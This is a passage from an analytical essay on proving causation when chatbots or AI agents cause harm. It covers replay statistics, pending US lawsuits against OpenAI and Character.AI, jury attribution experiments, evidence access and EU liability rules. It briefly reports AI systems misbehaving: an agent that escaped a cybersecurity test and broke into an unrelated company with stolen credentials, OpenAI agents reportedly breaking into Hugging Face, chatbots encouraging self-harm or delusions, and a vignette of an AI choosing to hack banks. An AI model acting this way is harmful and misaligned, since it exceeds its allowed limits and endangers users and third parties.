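The man still has to show that the reply caused his injury. If such a reply makes the injury 1.5 times as likely, the probability that it caused the injury is 33 percent, and the probability for the whole chain, from missing safeguard to injury, is 0.90 × 0.33, or about 30 percent. If the reply makes the injury three times as likely, those probabilities rise to 67 percent and about 60 percent. The probability for the whole chain exceeds 50 percent only if the reply makes the injury more than 2.25 times as likely.

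Besides the formula's assumptions about injuries, multiplying the two figures requires several others:

- Whether the safeguard would stop a harmful reply is independent of whether that reply would cause an injury.
- The safeguard affects the injury only through this reply. It doesn't, for example, drive the man to a worse chatbot.
- The safeguard never produces a harmful reply that the released model would have avoided.
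- The replays match that night, and the increase in risk compares the harmful reply with the reply he would otherwise have received, not with having no chatbot at all.

The independence assumption could easily be wrong. Suppose harmful replies triple the risk on average, but all of the extra risk comes from the 4 in 40 that get past the safeguard. The safeguard would then have prevented no injuries, and the probability for the chain would be zero instead of 60 percent. If all of the extra risk came from the 36 replies that the safeguard stops, the probability would be 67 percent.

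The 90 percent figure also depends on how the two versions' random choices would have been related, which nobody can observe. If those choices were unrelated, the version with the safeguard would have given a harmless reply 96 percent of the time, whatever the released version did. Ninety percent is the lowest figure compatible with the two rates.

With only 100 replays of each version, sampling error also makes the share uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from about 73 to 96 percent. At 73 percent, even a threefold increase in risk leaves the chain just below one half. A thousand replays of each version with the same results would narrow the interval to between 86 and 93 percent.

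More replays can't improve the estimate of how the reply affected the man. Even if the safeguard prevented every harmful reply, a 1.5-fold increase in risk would limit the probability of the whole causal chain to 33 percent. Evidence about his own actions could raise that limit, for example if he had put the plan aside before the reply and returned to it minutes afterwards.

### Open weights and teams of agents

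Publishing a model's weights helps with replay because anyone can keep an exact copy. But whoever runs the model chooses the system prompt, may have trained the model further and may keep no logs. Hosting companies can also run the same weights differently. Abraham and Bucknall found that Together AI disclosed the numerical precision at which it ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, while Groq did not.

Users can also remove safeguards from an open model. If half of the people who received harmful replies would have removed the safeguard in the example, the missing safeguard would account for only 45 percent of those replies, instead of 90. Even with a threefold increase in risk, the probability of the whole causal chain would then be only 30 percent.

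When an incident involves several agents, investigators have to identify the version of each one. If they have a 90 percent chance of identifying each of five agents, and the chances are independent, they will identify all five only 59 percent of the time. Dividing the blame also takes much more computation. A run with 20 steps has about a million combinations of steps to hold fixed or repeat, so Shah's tool estimates Shapley values from a sample of them.

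Logs of real incidents can be far longer than those in the benchmarks. The long logs in the Who&When benchmark average 29 steps. Hilbert mentions an agent that escaped from a cybersecurity test and used stolen credentials to break into an unrelated company. Its campaign lasted four and a half days, and about 17,600 of its actions were recovered.

The definition of a decisive mistake can also determine which agent is blamed. If one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent misses it, Zhang and colleagues would blame the first agent because its mistake came earlier. Chen and colleagues would blame the fact-checking agent because the team could still have recovered until the check failed. If the agents came from different companies, each company could cite a published definition to blame the other, even though both mistakes caused the failure under the but-for test.

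## The court record and access to evidence

No court has yet had to decide whether evidence of this kind is good enough. Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, reviewed federal court dockets and the websites of state attorneys general and found that by 25 October 2026 no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury. None seems to have done so by early December either. A wellness-app company published the review. It doesn't cover state court dockets, where most private suits against OpenAI are pending, but a first verdict against a chatbot company there would have been national news.

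The court record consists of allegations, early rulings and settlements. A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and considers only whether they would support a legal claim. A settlement ends the case without anyone deciding whether the allegations are true. Whether the AI system caused the harm remains undecided until a judge or jury has weighed the evidence.

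| Case | Position in early December 2026 | Decision on causation |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Most claims survived a motion to dismiss, then the parties settled | None |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | Pending in California with similar suits | None |
| Nine state suits against OpenAI | Pending | None |
| First social media test trial, against Meta and Google | Verdict for the plaintiff in March 2026 | Jury found causation |

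### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued in a federal court in Florida in October 2024, alleging that the Character.AI app had caused the death of her 14-year-old son. The defendants were the company behind the app, its two co-founders, Google and Google's parent, Alphabet. They argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred all her claims, and that the app was not a product.

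In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. According to Moen, she dismissed Alphabet from the case and threw out the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress. She accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech but was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She also held that the app was a product so far as the claims concerned defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Her examples were the alleged lack of age verification and reporting tools.

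That distinction would apply to the claim of the man in the earlier example. A missing safeguard for long conversations looks like a defect in the app, while the reply that endorsed his plan looks like an idea expressed in the app. It is less clear how a court would classify training that makes a model too agreeable. If he could sue only over the missing safeguard, he would have to prove that it would have changed the reply. Replaying the conversation could help show this.

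The parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle, and the plaintiffs dismissed the case permanently on 15 October. The docket doesn't include the terms. A plaintiff in New York described her agreement as part of a "global settlement" with "numerous claimants", and Moen lists three other family suits against the company that ended in the same month.

These settlements are weak evidence that the chatbot caused the injuries, because a company might settle even if it thought the plaintiff would probably lose. In a hypothetical case with a 20 percent chance of a $50 million verdict and $5 million in legal costs, the company would save money on average by settling for anything under $15 million.

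Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October, three days before the *Garcia* dismissal. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while it reorganises its debts. Injured users who haven't settled will probably have to compete with Character Technologies' other creditors for payment, which is the problem Shavell's asset limit describes.

### Raine v. OpenAI

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in 2025, allege that ChatGPT coached him to kill himself. According to the law journal article *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), they argue that ChatGPT is a defective product because it did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect.

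OpenAI responded in November 2025 that a full reading of the chat history shows that the teenager's death "was not caused by ChatGPT". The company said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also said that he had told the chatbot about recurring suicidal thoughts and other risk factors going back several years before he first used it, and that GPT-4o had passed its pre-release tests.

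The referrals are evidence that OpenAI took some care, but they don't show that the other replies were harmless, because a single reply could cause an injury even after 100 good ones.

Earlier illness doesn't excuse a defendant in tort law, which generally requires injurers to take their victims as they find them. It can still matter to causation, because it raises the chance that the injury would have happened anyway. How much it matters depends on how a chatbot affects risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user with no history of illness has a 2 percent risk of injury, and that harmful conversations raise it to 5 percent. The probability of causation is 60 percent. Now take a user whose illness alone gives him a 6 percent risk:

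- If the conversations add the same 3 percentage points, his risk is 9 percent and the probability of causation falls to 33 percent.
- If they multiply his risk by the same factor of 2.5, his risk is 15 percent and the probability stays at 60 percent.

Nobody has measured which of these is closer to the truth, so a history like the one OpenAI describes could be a strong defence or almost irrelevant. Experts for each side will be able to make a respectable argument.

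The pre-release tests are relevant to whether OpenAI was careful, not to what caused the death. They may also have covered an earlier version of GPT-4o than the one he used, because the model came out in May 2024.

*Raine* is easier to investigate than many AI cases because both sides have the conversations. OpenAI (2025) said that the complaint quoted the chats selectively and that the company had given the court the transcripts under seal. The family later chose to keep only part of them sealed. The jury will probably see what ChatGPT wrote, and the dispute will be over what would have happened if ChatGPT had not written it.

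### The other private suits

California has combined *Raine* with similar suits from several counties in one proceeding in San Francisco (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). In July, plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge that the number of suits could soon rise from about two dozen to 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). The litigation could last for years.

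Combining the suits should make general causation cheaper to investigate, since the plaintiffs can share experts and evidence about GPT-4o. Each family must still prove specific causation for its own relative.

The Star's *After deaths, lawsuits against AI companies test a new strategy* (2026) reports that the lawsuits have been compared to tobacco litigation because the plaintiffs treat GPT-4o as a defective product. The comparison is weak on causation. Smokers are at least ten times as likely as non-smokers to get lung cancer, which implies a probability of at least 90 percent that smoking caused the cancer in a typical smoker who has it. No study of chatbots has found a comparable increase in the risk of a serious injury.

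Some suits concern violence against other people. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself after using ChatGPT. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) describes a state suit over whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing and a federal suit over whether it contributed to his suicide. In April, a federal judge refused to pause the federal suit because he had substantial doubt that the state suit would resolve everything in it. The ruling was procedural, but it illustrates that the same conversations can raise two causal questions with different answers.

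OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI argues it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. If the judge agrees, the case could end before anyone examines whether ChatGPT made the shooting more likely.

### The state suits

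Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October with coordinated complaints that share lawyers and long identical passages. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) summarises the eight complaints. The states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful, especially to children. They say ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and promoted, assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also accuse the company of rushing from one release to the next with too little safety testing.

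No court had ruled on any of these suits by 25 October. Many of the claims resemble ones that states made against Meta, which settled in August.

The states rely mainly on consumer-protection law, which generally lets a state win by proving that a company misled the public. The state doesn't normally have to prove that the product caused a particular person's injury, so it can avoid most of the difficulties the Raine family faces.

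Pre-release tests could be decisive in this type of claim. If a developer had found encouraging replies in 1 of every 100,000 conversations with distressed users and still advertised its chatbot as safe for them, a state could use that result as evidence without estimating relative risk. A developer that never ran the test would have little basis for the advertisement. Developers therefore have less reason to avoid testing under this type of claim than under an injury suit, but they can avoid much of the liability by making weaker promises about safety.

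### The verdict against Meta and Google

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found against Meta and Google in the first test trial over social media and children's mental health. The plaintiff, a young woman who had used Meta's Instagram and Google's YouTube since childhood, blamed features such as endless scrolling for her poor mental health. The companies blamed other difficulties in her life, including her family circumstances.

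Jurors in California decide whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm. The conduct must have contributed more than trivially, but it needn't be the only cause, so the plaintiff could win even if the jury believed that her family circumstances had also harmed her. In most cases, the standard also includes the but-for test, which requires that the harm would not have occurred without the conduct.

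The same standard will probably apply to the ChatGPT suits in San Francisco, but a death is harder to attribute than a long illness. Jurors can conclude that an app worsened years of depression without deciding that the plaintiff would otherwise have been well, but for a suicide they have to decide whether the person would have died anyway.

Rival causes are a main dispute in the next trials too. In September, the two sides argued over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the plaintiffs' homes, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*. Excluding such evidence would prevent jurors from comparing the app with the most obvious alternative explanation, but if they hear it, they may blame the family even when the app made things worse.

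The verdict makes it less likely that juries will reject every causal claim about software and mental health, but it is weak evidence of how often they will accept one. Law360's *Social Media Cos. Fight Bid To Merge 2 Bellwether Trials In LA* describes the next two plaintiffs as the second and third out of thousands, and a lawyer for Meta called even those two "fundamentally different cases".

### How people assign causality to AI

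Jurors in a chatbot trial would have to compare the contributions of a user, an AI system and its developer. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments on how British and American adults make such comparisons. Participants read about an AI system that hacked bank accounts or, in one experiment, about a person who did so on an AI's instructions. They rated each party's causal role, blame and ability to foresee the outcome from 0 to 100, and judged how likely the outcome would have been without each party.

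When a user asked the AI only to make money and it chose hacking on its own, 50 participants gave the AI an average causality rating of 80 and the user 42. In a second experiment, when the user ordered the hacking, the average ratings were 62 for the AI and 82 for the user. Participants who read that version thought the outcome would have been about as unlikely without the AI as without the user. Their causality ratings therefore reflected more than but-for judgements, and the user's intention and the AI's apparent lack of freedom seem to have mattered too.

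This could weaken the cases of plaintiffs like the man. A juror might accept that he would not have acted without the chatbot's reply and still see his own decision as the real cause.

The fourth experiment added a developer. In one version, the developer's pre-release tests showed that the AI could attack banks, but the developer released it anyway to beat competitors. In the other version, the developer hadn't run the tests. Participants gave the developer who ignored the results a causality rating of 78, and the rating for the developer who hadn't tested was not significantly different. Mentioning a developer also lowered the user's ratings, and the drop was significant when the AI had chosen the hacking itself. The AI's ratings were largely unchanged.

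If jurors react the same way, a developer gains little by avoiding tests. That would be good news, given the incentives Ramakrishnan describes, but the two versions also differed in what the user asked for. The user ordered the hacking in the version with ignored results and made an innocent request in the version without tests, so the two differences could have offset each other. No version had a developer that tested carefully and found nothing wrong, the case closer to OpenAI's account of GPT-4o.

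Real jurors hear from experts, get instructions from a judge and deliberate together. They would also be judging an injury to the user, whereas the victims in these stories were strangers who lost money. The experiments are most useful as evidence of the intuitions lawyers will have to work with, and they are a poor basis for predicting verdicts.

### Outcomes with and without evidence

A plaintiff needs access to a replay, a test result or a system log before they can use it. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) examines how much this access mattered in 168 legal cases from 2012 to 2025. In each case, someone contested an algorithm's role in a decision on a matter such as a job, housing, credit, health care or a criminal sentence.

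Stewart counted access as full if plaintiffs got the system's inputs, its outputs, and either its logic or enough comparable cases to argue about what would have happened with different inputs. Access was partial if they got only outputs or patterns in aggregate data. Stewart counted a judgment, an injunction, a regulator's finding or a settlement of at least $50,000 as a win.

| Access to evidence | Won | Lost | Ongoing | Share of resolved cases won |
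|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

Plaintiffs won 101 of the 109 resolved cases in which they had some access to the evidence, and 1 of the 11 in which they had none. All six losses with full access were suits against online platforms, which won because of Section 230, an American law that protects them from liability for what their users post. Stewart concludes that a plaintiff needs both access to the evidence and a claim that the law recognises.

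The US employment regulator succeeded in its case against iTutorGroup, which settled for $365,000. One rejected applicant could have proved little, but the results for many applicants showed that the company's software filtered out people over 55. In *State v. Loomis*, by contrast, a man challenged a court's use of a secret risk score in his sentencing, but he couldn't verify the score and lost.

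Chance doesn't explain the gap in the table. With only 11 cases, the true success rate without access could be as high as 41 percent, but that is still far below the 93 percent with access. The ongoing cases don't explain the gap either. Even if every ongoing case without access succeeded and every ongoing case with access failed, the success rate would still be higher with access, at 72 percent compared with 64 percent.

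Selection is a much bigger problem, and Stewart says it almost certainly affects the result. Judges tend to dismiss weak claims before the parties exchange evidence, so the weakness of a claim can cause both the lack of access and the loss. The search for regulators' cases also covered consent decrees, formal findings and settlements above $50,000, most of which would count as wins. Regulators usually have good access to evidence, so including these outcomes would have raised the success rate for cases with access.

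The coding may have widened the gap further. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the plaintiffs could make specific, testable claims about the system, and no access if their claims stayed general. Plaintiffs with stronger cases are more likely to make specific claims. Stewart coded every case alone and, when re-coding 50 of them two weeks later, reached the same result on access in 47. That shows consistency, but a second coder might have classified some cases differently.

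The study shows that plaintiffs without evidence rarely win, but not how many of them would have won with it. Its figures also don't apply directly to chatbot injuries, because a rejected job application, like a wrongful refund, is itself the harm.

Stewart proposes letting people test an algorithm before they sue by changing its inputs, without seeing how it works inside. A rejected borrower could enter a different income and see whether the decision changed. For the man, the equivalent would be to replay the conversation without his earlier messages or with a safeguard added.

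### Barriers to getting the evidence

American courts can order a company to hand over evidence, but the plaintiff may first have to show why it is needed. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, point out that a plaintiff often can't show that a model's details matter without seeing them, and the company can refuse to disclose them until the plaintiff has shown that they matter. The company can also object that the material is a trade secret, that it would expose other users' private data, or that producing it would cost too much.

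Cen and colleagues found 24 criminal proceedings with disputes over access to the source code of TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA evidence. Courts refused to order disclosure in 21 of them.

In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)*, a California court thought published descriptions of the method and existing validation studies were enough. In *State v. Pickett*, a New Jersey court disagreed, noting that the program's developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies. The defence could also cite an audit of FST, a program based on the same method, which found that FST left out some data in a way that could overstate the likelihood of guilt. Nobody could have learned this from the published method, and the auditors had FST's code only because another court had ordered its disclosure in an earlier case.

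The same issue could arise in *Raine*. If OpenAI relies on its own pre-release tests to show that it was careful, the parents' experts will want to see the prompts, the grading instructions and the failed runs, and perhaps to run their own tests. A court that accepted a summary of the results as sufficient would be reasoning much like the court in *Chubbs*. The parents have an advantage over most of the TrueAllele defendants, because American civil procedure generally gives parties broad rights to demand evidence from each other.

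Cen and colleagues identify seven things that companies tend to have and their opponents tend to lack: models, data, documentation, logs, expertise, computing power and infrastructure. Debates about access have focused on the first four. But a plaintiff who won a copy of a large model's weights would still need servers to run the model, the software built around it in the product, and an expert who understood both and didn't work for an AI company.

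They also argue that one kind of access can often replace another. If the developer lets the man's expert send messages to the old version and change its system prompt, the expert could run most of the replays he needs, given the logs and enough computing power. The developer could keep its weights secret, but the expert couldn't examine the model's internal activity. The developer must also have kept the old version, and OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026.

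Victims of another person's violence have no copy of the attacker's conversations with an AI. After the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, victims, their families and the provincial government sued OpenAI in California over the attacker's use of ChatGPT. On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered OpenAI to make the attacker's conversations public on 8 December (Faisal, 2026, *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs*). She allowed narrow redactions, such as for advice on making weapons, and found that the company hadn't given specific, compelling reasons for secrecy.

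The plaintiffs had asked for those redactions, so they seem to have had the conversations already. The order will probably help outside researchers more than it helps them. The public also rarely sees such evidence before a trial. Cen and colleagues found that when courts forced companies to disclose clear flaws in their systems, the cases often settled, which can keep the best evidence of causation out of the public record.

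One proposal for resolving disputes over access before trial is a three-part test for judges, based on the existing legal ideas of relevance, necessity and proportionality. The test starts from what the plaintiff has to prove for the particular claim and considers reasonable alternatives to the access requested. Under this test, a claim about a missing safeguard might justify replays of the old version, while a claim about misleading advertising might require only the test results and internal messages about them. However, a judge can't order a company to produce logs or a model version that no longer exists, so the plaintiff would need a presumption or some other rule to make up for the missing evidence.

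## Legal rules for cases where causation is hard to prove

Courts can't wait for better science before deciding a case, so the law needs rules about who loses when evidence is missing. Several of these rules let an injured person win without proving every step. A common one is a presumption, which treats a fact as proved unless the other side disproves it.

In a negligence claim, the man in the example has to prove that the developer's carelessness led to the harmful reply and that the reply led to his injury. In the replay example, the first link had a probability of 90 percent. The second had a probability of only 33 percent if the reply made the injury 1.5 times as likely. Many rules lawyers propose for AI help claimants prove the first link, but he mostly needs help with the second.

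### The revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products whether or not they were careless. It covers products that first reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed this date from 9 December.

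Each member state must write the directive into its own law by 9 December. A post by the law firm Covington (2025), updated in August 2026, listed three countries that had done so (Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania) and eight that had published bills.

The directive treats software as a product, even if people use it over the internet, but excludes free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property or loss of data.

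A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but courts must presume some of these facts:

- They must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence as required, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
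- They must presume causation if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind "typically consistent" with the defect.
- They must presume a defect, causation or both if the claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving them, despite disclosure, and shows that they are likely.

The manufacturer can rebut all of these presumptions.

### The man's claim under the directive

Suppose the man lives in the EU and the developer released his chatbot in January 2027. His permanent injury is clearly a type of damage the directive covers.

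The developer might argue that the harmful reply was information, not a product. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) begins with recitals, introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret it. According to these recitals, information such as the content of an e-book is not a product, but a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm. A reply that the chatbot composes for one user seems closer to behaviour than to the content of an e-book, though a court could disagree.

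To get evidence from the developer, the man first has to make his claim plausible, which the chat log and his hospital records would probably do. The court can then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence it has, such as the system prompt and the results of pre-release tests. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.

It is less clear whether a court could order a replay. The recitals mention new documents that a defendant makes by compiling or classifying existing evidence, but a replay produces evidence that did not exist before. Countries already differ even on whether courts can order newly compiled documents. Covington reports that Denmark's bill expressly allows this, while Finland's bill limits orders to how a party presents existing evidence.

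If a developer refuses to disclose evidence it holds, the law presumes that its product is defective. If it deleted the logs before the man sued, it may have nothing to disclose, and this presumption might not apply. The law also presumes a defect when a product breaks safety rules, and the recitals extend that presumption to products that lack legally required logging. This would help the man only if some law required his chatbot to keep logs.

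The presumption for obvious malfunctions probably won't help him, because he would have to show that the malfunction caused his injury, which is what he has trouble proving. He would do better to argue directly that the public is entitled to expect a chatbot not to endorse a plan for self-harm. The log is good evidence for this argument, and he doesn't have to show that the developer was careless or identify the missing safeguard.

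The recitals would also let a court treat a product as defective if it belongs to the same production series as one already proved defective. All users of one model version use the same weights, so a judgment for one user might cover many others, as long as each can show which version they used.

To establish causation, the claimant would rely on the presumption about typical damage, since self-harm is the kind of damage one would expect from a chatbot that encourages it. But under the recitals, courts should rely mainly on similar cases in which the defect typically caused the damage, and no court has yet decided such a case about a chatbot. The developer would point out that general causation has not been established.

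If the court presumes causation, the developer can try to show that the claimant would have been injured without the reply. When the reply makes the injury 1.5 times as likely, the probability of that is 67 percent, which would be enough in a court that requires a fact to be more likely than not, but not in one that requires, say, 90 percent. If each side had to meet a 90 percent standard using only the relative risk, whoever had the burden of proof would lose at any relative risk between about 1.1 and 10, so the presumption could decide most cases by itself.

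The presumption for excessive difficulty helps claimants in AI cases because they don't have to explain how the system works. But the man would still have to show that the defect was a likely cause of his injury. The recitals contrast this standard with the high probability that national courts often require. If "likely" means more than 50 percent, the rule mainly helps claimants who would already meet the American standard, and the man, at 33 percent, would still lose. But a court could read "a likely cause" more generously, since an injury can have several likely causes.

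The developer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available while it controlled the product. Its own ignorance is not enough, so avoiding tests doesn't help it qualify for this defence, and better tests will make the defence harder to use. Covington lists nine countries that have kept the defence, while Finland's bill doesn't include it.

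Finally, a court can reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was also at fault. It would have to decide whether someone in the man's condition can be at fault for acting on the reply.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims that someone had been careless. According to the Commission's *Questions and answers* (2022), it would have covered companies as well as individuals, and every kind of damage that national law compensates, including violations of privacy.

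According to the draft on EU Monitor, a claimant who had proved fault could have benefited from a presumption that the defendant's fault caused the AI system's output. The man would still have had to prove that the output caused his injury. Even if the link from fault to output were certain, the probability of the whole causal chain would have risen only from about 30 to 33 percent. The presumption would have helped a rejected job applicant much more, because the output would itself be the harm.

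The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, citing a lack of agreement. Fault-based claims therefore depend on national tort law, as the law firm Baker McKenzie notes. That May, Parliament's internal market committee rejected the proposal by 32 votes to 15, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*.

The dispute returned in a plenary debate on 22 October 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members called for new liability rules. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. Soares (2026) reports in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* that the Commission defended the withdrawal by citing resistance from national governments and the revised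 Product Liability Directive.

Brando Benifei, a Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, argued that its fines punish companies without compensating victims. He is right, and the Product Liability Directive fills only part of the gap. Stanciuc writes that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026. Hugging Face can't claim under the directive because it is a company. The directive may also not cover harm a model causes during internal testing, because the model may not yet be on the market. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, wants a liability act that covers testing and development.

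### Weil and Ramakrishnan on proof

In the United States, Weil argues that opaque models are a reason to prefer strict liability. As Ramakrishnan summarises the argument, a plaintiff who shows that a developer skipped a safety test must also show that the test would have prevented the injury, which is difficult when nobody can trace the cause through the model's inner workings. Under strict liability, the plaintiff would only have to show that the model caused the injury. In the earlier chain of four steps, each 80 percent likely, only the last would remain, so the probability would rise from 41 to 80 percent.

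Ramakrishnan answers that courts don't need to look inside the model, just as they don't need to explain how an employee's brain works to decide whether the employer was careless in hiring that person. More importantly, courts often relax the requirements for proving causation when the normal rules would defeat a whole class of plausible claims, and he gives several examples.

The first is the heeding presumption. If a company failed to warn of a danger, some courts presume that the injured person would have followed a warning, because the person may be unable to prove it. A court could also presume that the man would have listened to a reply urging him to call a crisis line. But most of the chatbot's earlier replies did urge him to get help, so the developer could argue that he would have ignored another. OpenAI could make the same argument in *Raine* about ChatGPT's referrals.

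In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman died after a naval hospital told her to take twice the maximum dose of a drug. Experts testified that the drug had caused her illness, but it was hard to prove that the normal dose would have been safe. Judge Guido Calabresi ruled that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident happens, a court can find that the negligence caused it. This rule suits cases where a safeguard was missing. It helps less with the man's second link, because the *Zuchowicz* court had expert evidence that the drug caused the illness.

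Many companies sold DES, a drug for pregnant women that later caused cancer in some of their daughters. The daughters often couldn't tell which company had made the pills their mothers took. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's highest court let them recover damages from manufacturers in proportion to each one's share of the market, a rule known as market-share liability.

The same rule could help victims of a cyberattack who can't identify the model the attacker used. But DES was essentially the same drug whoever made it, whereas AI models differ in how dangerous they are. Suppose two developers each have half the market, and one model is ten times as likely as the other to help an attacker. The safer model would be involved in about 9 percent of the attacks, but its developer would pay half the damages. The rule would therefore weaken the incentive to build a safer model.

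Courts can be lenient partly because a jury usually decides carelessness and causation together in a single verdict. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a sailor was last seen more than five hours before anyone noticed he was missing, and the captain did not try to rescue him. The court made the shipowner pay full damages, even though a search might well have failed.

In most of these cases, courts are lenient by letting the plaintiff go before a jury, which may still decide that the defendant didn't cause the harm. A few courts go further and require the defendant to disprove causation. California's highest court did so in *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), after two people drowned in a hotel pool that had no lifeguard.

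Ramakrishnan seems to have the better argument about the first link, especially if a court can order replays. But strict liability still requires proof of the second link. In his example of a child with an existing mental illness who dies by suicide after talking to a chatbot, the family has to connect the death to the chatbot under either rule. Negligence might even help the family, because strong evidence of carelessness can persuade a judge to accept weaker evidence of causation. Ramakrishnan suggests that judges might be stricter about causation if they no longer considered carelessness, though he calls this speculative.

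### The malfunction doctrine

Ramakrishnan proposes a malfunction doctrine under which plaintiffs would not have to show what the developer did wrong. It resembles *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a rule that lets a jury infer carelessness from the kind of accident that happened.

The doctrine would cover a model that encourages a user to commit suicide or confirms a user's delusion that relatives are plotting murder, whether a court defined a malfunction by comparison with human wrongdoing or by clear expectations of safety.

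One reason for the doctrine is that plaintiffs may struggle to find expert witnesses. Many experts outside the leading AI companies used to work for them, may still own shares in them, or need their permission to study unreleased models.

The doctrine is based on the assumption that a malfunction is good evidence of carelessness. Whether it is depends on how often careful developers' models malfunction, and with enough users, even a very careful developer will have some malfunctions. Suppose careless developers' chatbots encourage self-harm ten times as often as careful developers' do. If careless developers handle 10 percent of conversations, they account for about 53 percent of the replies that encourage self-harm. If they handle only 5 percent, they account for about 34 percent.

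The doctrine also leaves the plaintiff to prove causation. A judge might relax that requirement after a shocking malfunction, but courts usually require strong evidence of carelessness before doing so. If a single bad reply from an AI system served both as proof of carelessness and as the reason to relax proof of causation, the developer could lose the case even though the reply made no difference to the harm.

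Ramakrishnan also suggests rules that only a legislature could create. One would apply when a developer wrongfully causes a catastrophe without using a precaution that a comparable competitor used. The developer could face penalties or extra damages even if the missing precaution was only plausibly, rather than probably, a but-for cause. Another rule would impose extra damages for failing to investigate and disclose harm, which would give developers a reason to look for evidence.

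### Proportional liability

Under proportional liability, a defendant pays the damages multiplied by the probability that it caused the injury. A court would estimate that probability with the probability-of-causation formula, adjusted for evidence about the individual, and would not require it to exceed 50 percent.

Suppose 300 injured users each lose $1 million, and the court knows nothing about them except the relative risk:

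| Relative risk | Harm the chatbot caused | Paid under the normal standard | Paid if courts presume causation and the developer can't rebut it | Paid under proportional liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $100 million | $0 | $300 million | $100 million |
| 3 | $200 million | $300 million | $300 million | $200 million |

Only proportional liability makes the developer pay for the harm it caused in both cases, which gives it the right incentive to prevent that harm. But the rule compensates individuals inaccurately. At a relative risk of 1.5, the 100 people whom the chatbot injured and the 200 who would have been injured anyway all receive a third of their losses.

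Some American courts already do something similar in medical cases by compensating patients for a lost chance of recovery. In *Gardner*, proportional liability would have given the sailor's family a share of the damages equal to the chance that a search would have saved him.

Proportional liability is only as accurate as the estimate of relative risk. In the earlier table of light and heavy users, confounding gave a harmless chatbot an apparent relative risk of 2.4. Its developer would pay 59 percent of every injured heavy user's losses. Under the normal standard it would pay all of those losses, so proportional liability reduces the cost of the mistake. But it would also allow claims based on much weaker associations. At an apparent relative risk of 1.1, the developer would pay 9 percent of every loss, even though modest confounding could easily produce such a figure.

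### No-fault compensation funds

A no-fault fund pays people who meet certain conditions, whether or not anyone was careless. A tax on vaccines finances the American programme for vaccine injuries, which presumes causation if a listed injury appears within a set time after vaccination. The EU's Product Liability Directive lets member states use such schemes, preferably without public money, when no one is liable or the liable company is insolvent.

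A fund could pay the man even if the developer was bankrupt or nobody could identify the model. Someone would still have to decide which injuries qualify. In the opening example, where there were 14 injuries instead of 10, a fund that paid every injured user would spend about 71 percent of its money on injuries the chatbot didn't cause. That might be acceptable as social insurance, but it would be odd to charge AI developers for it.

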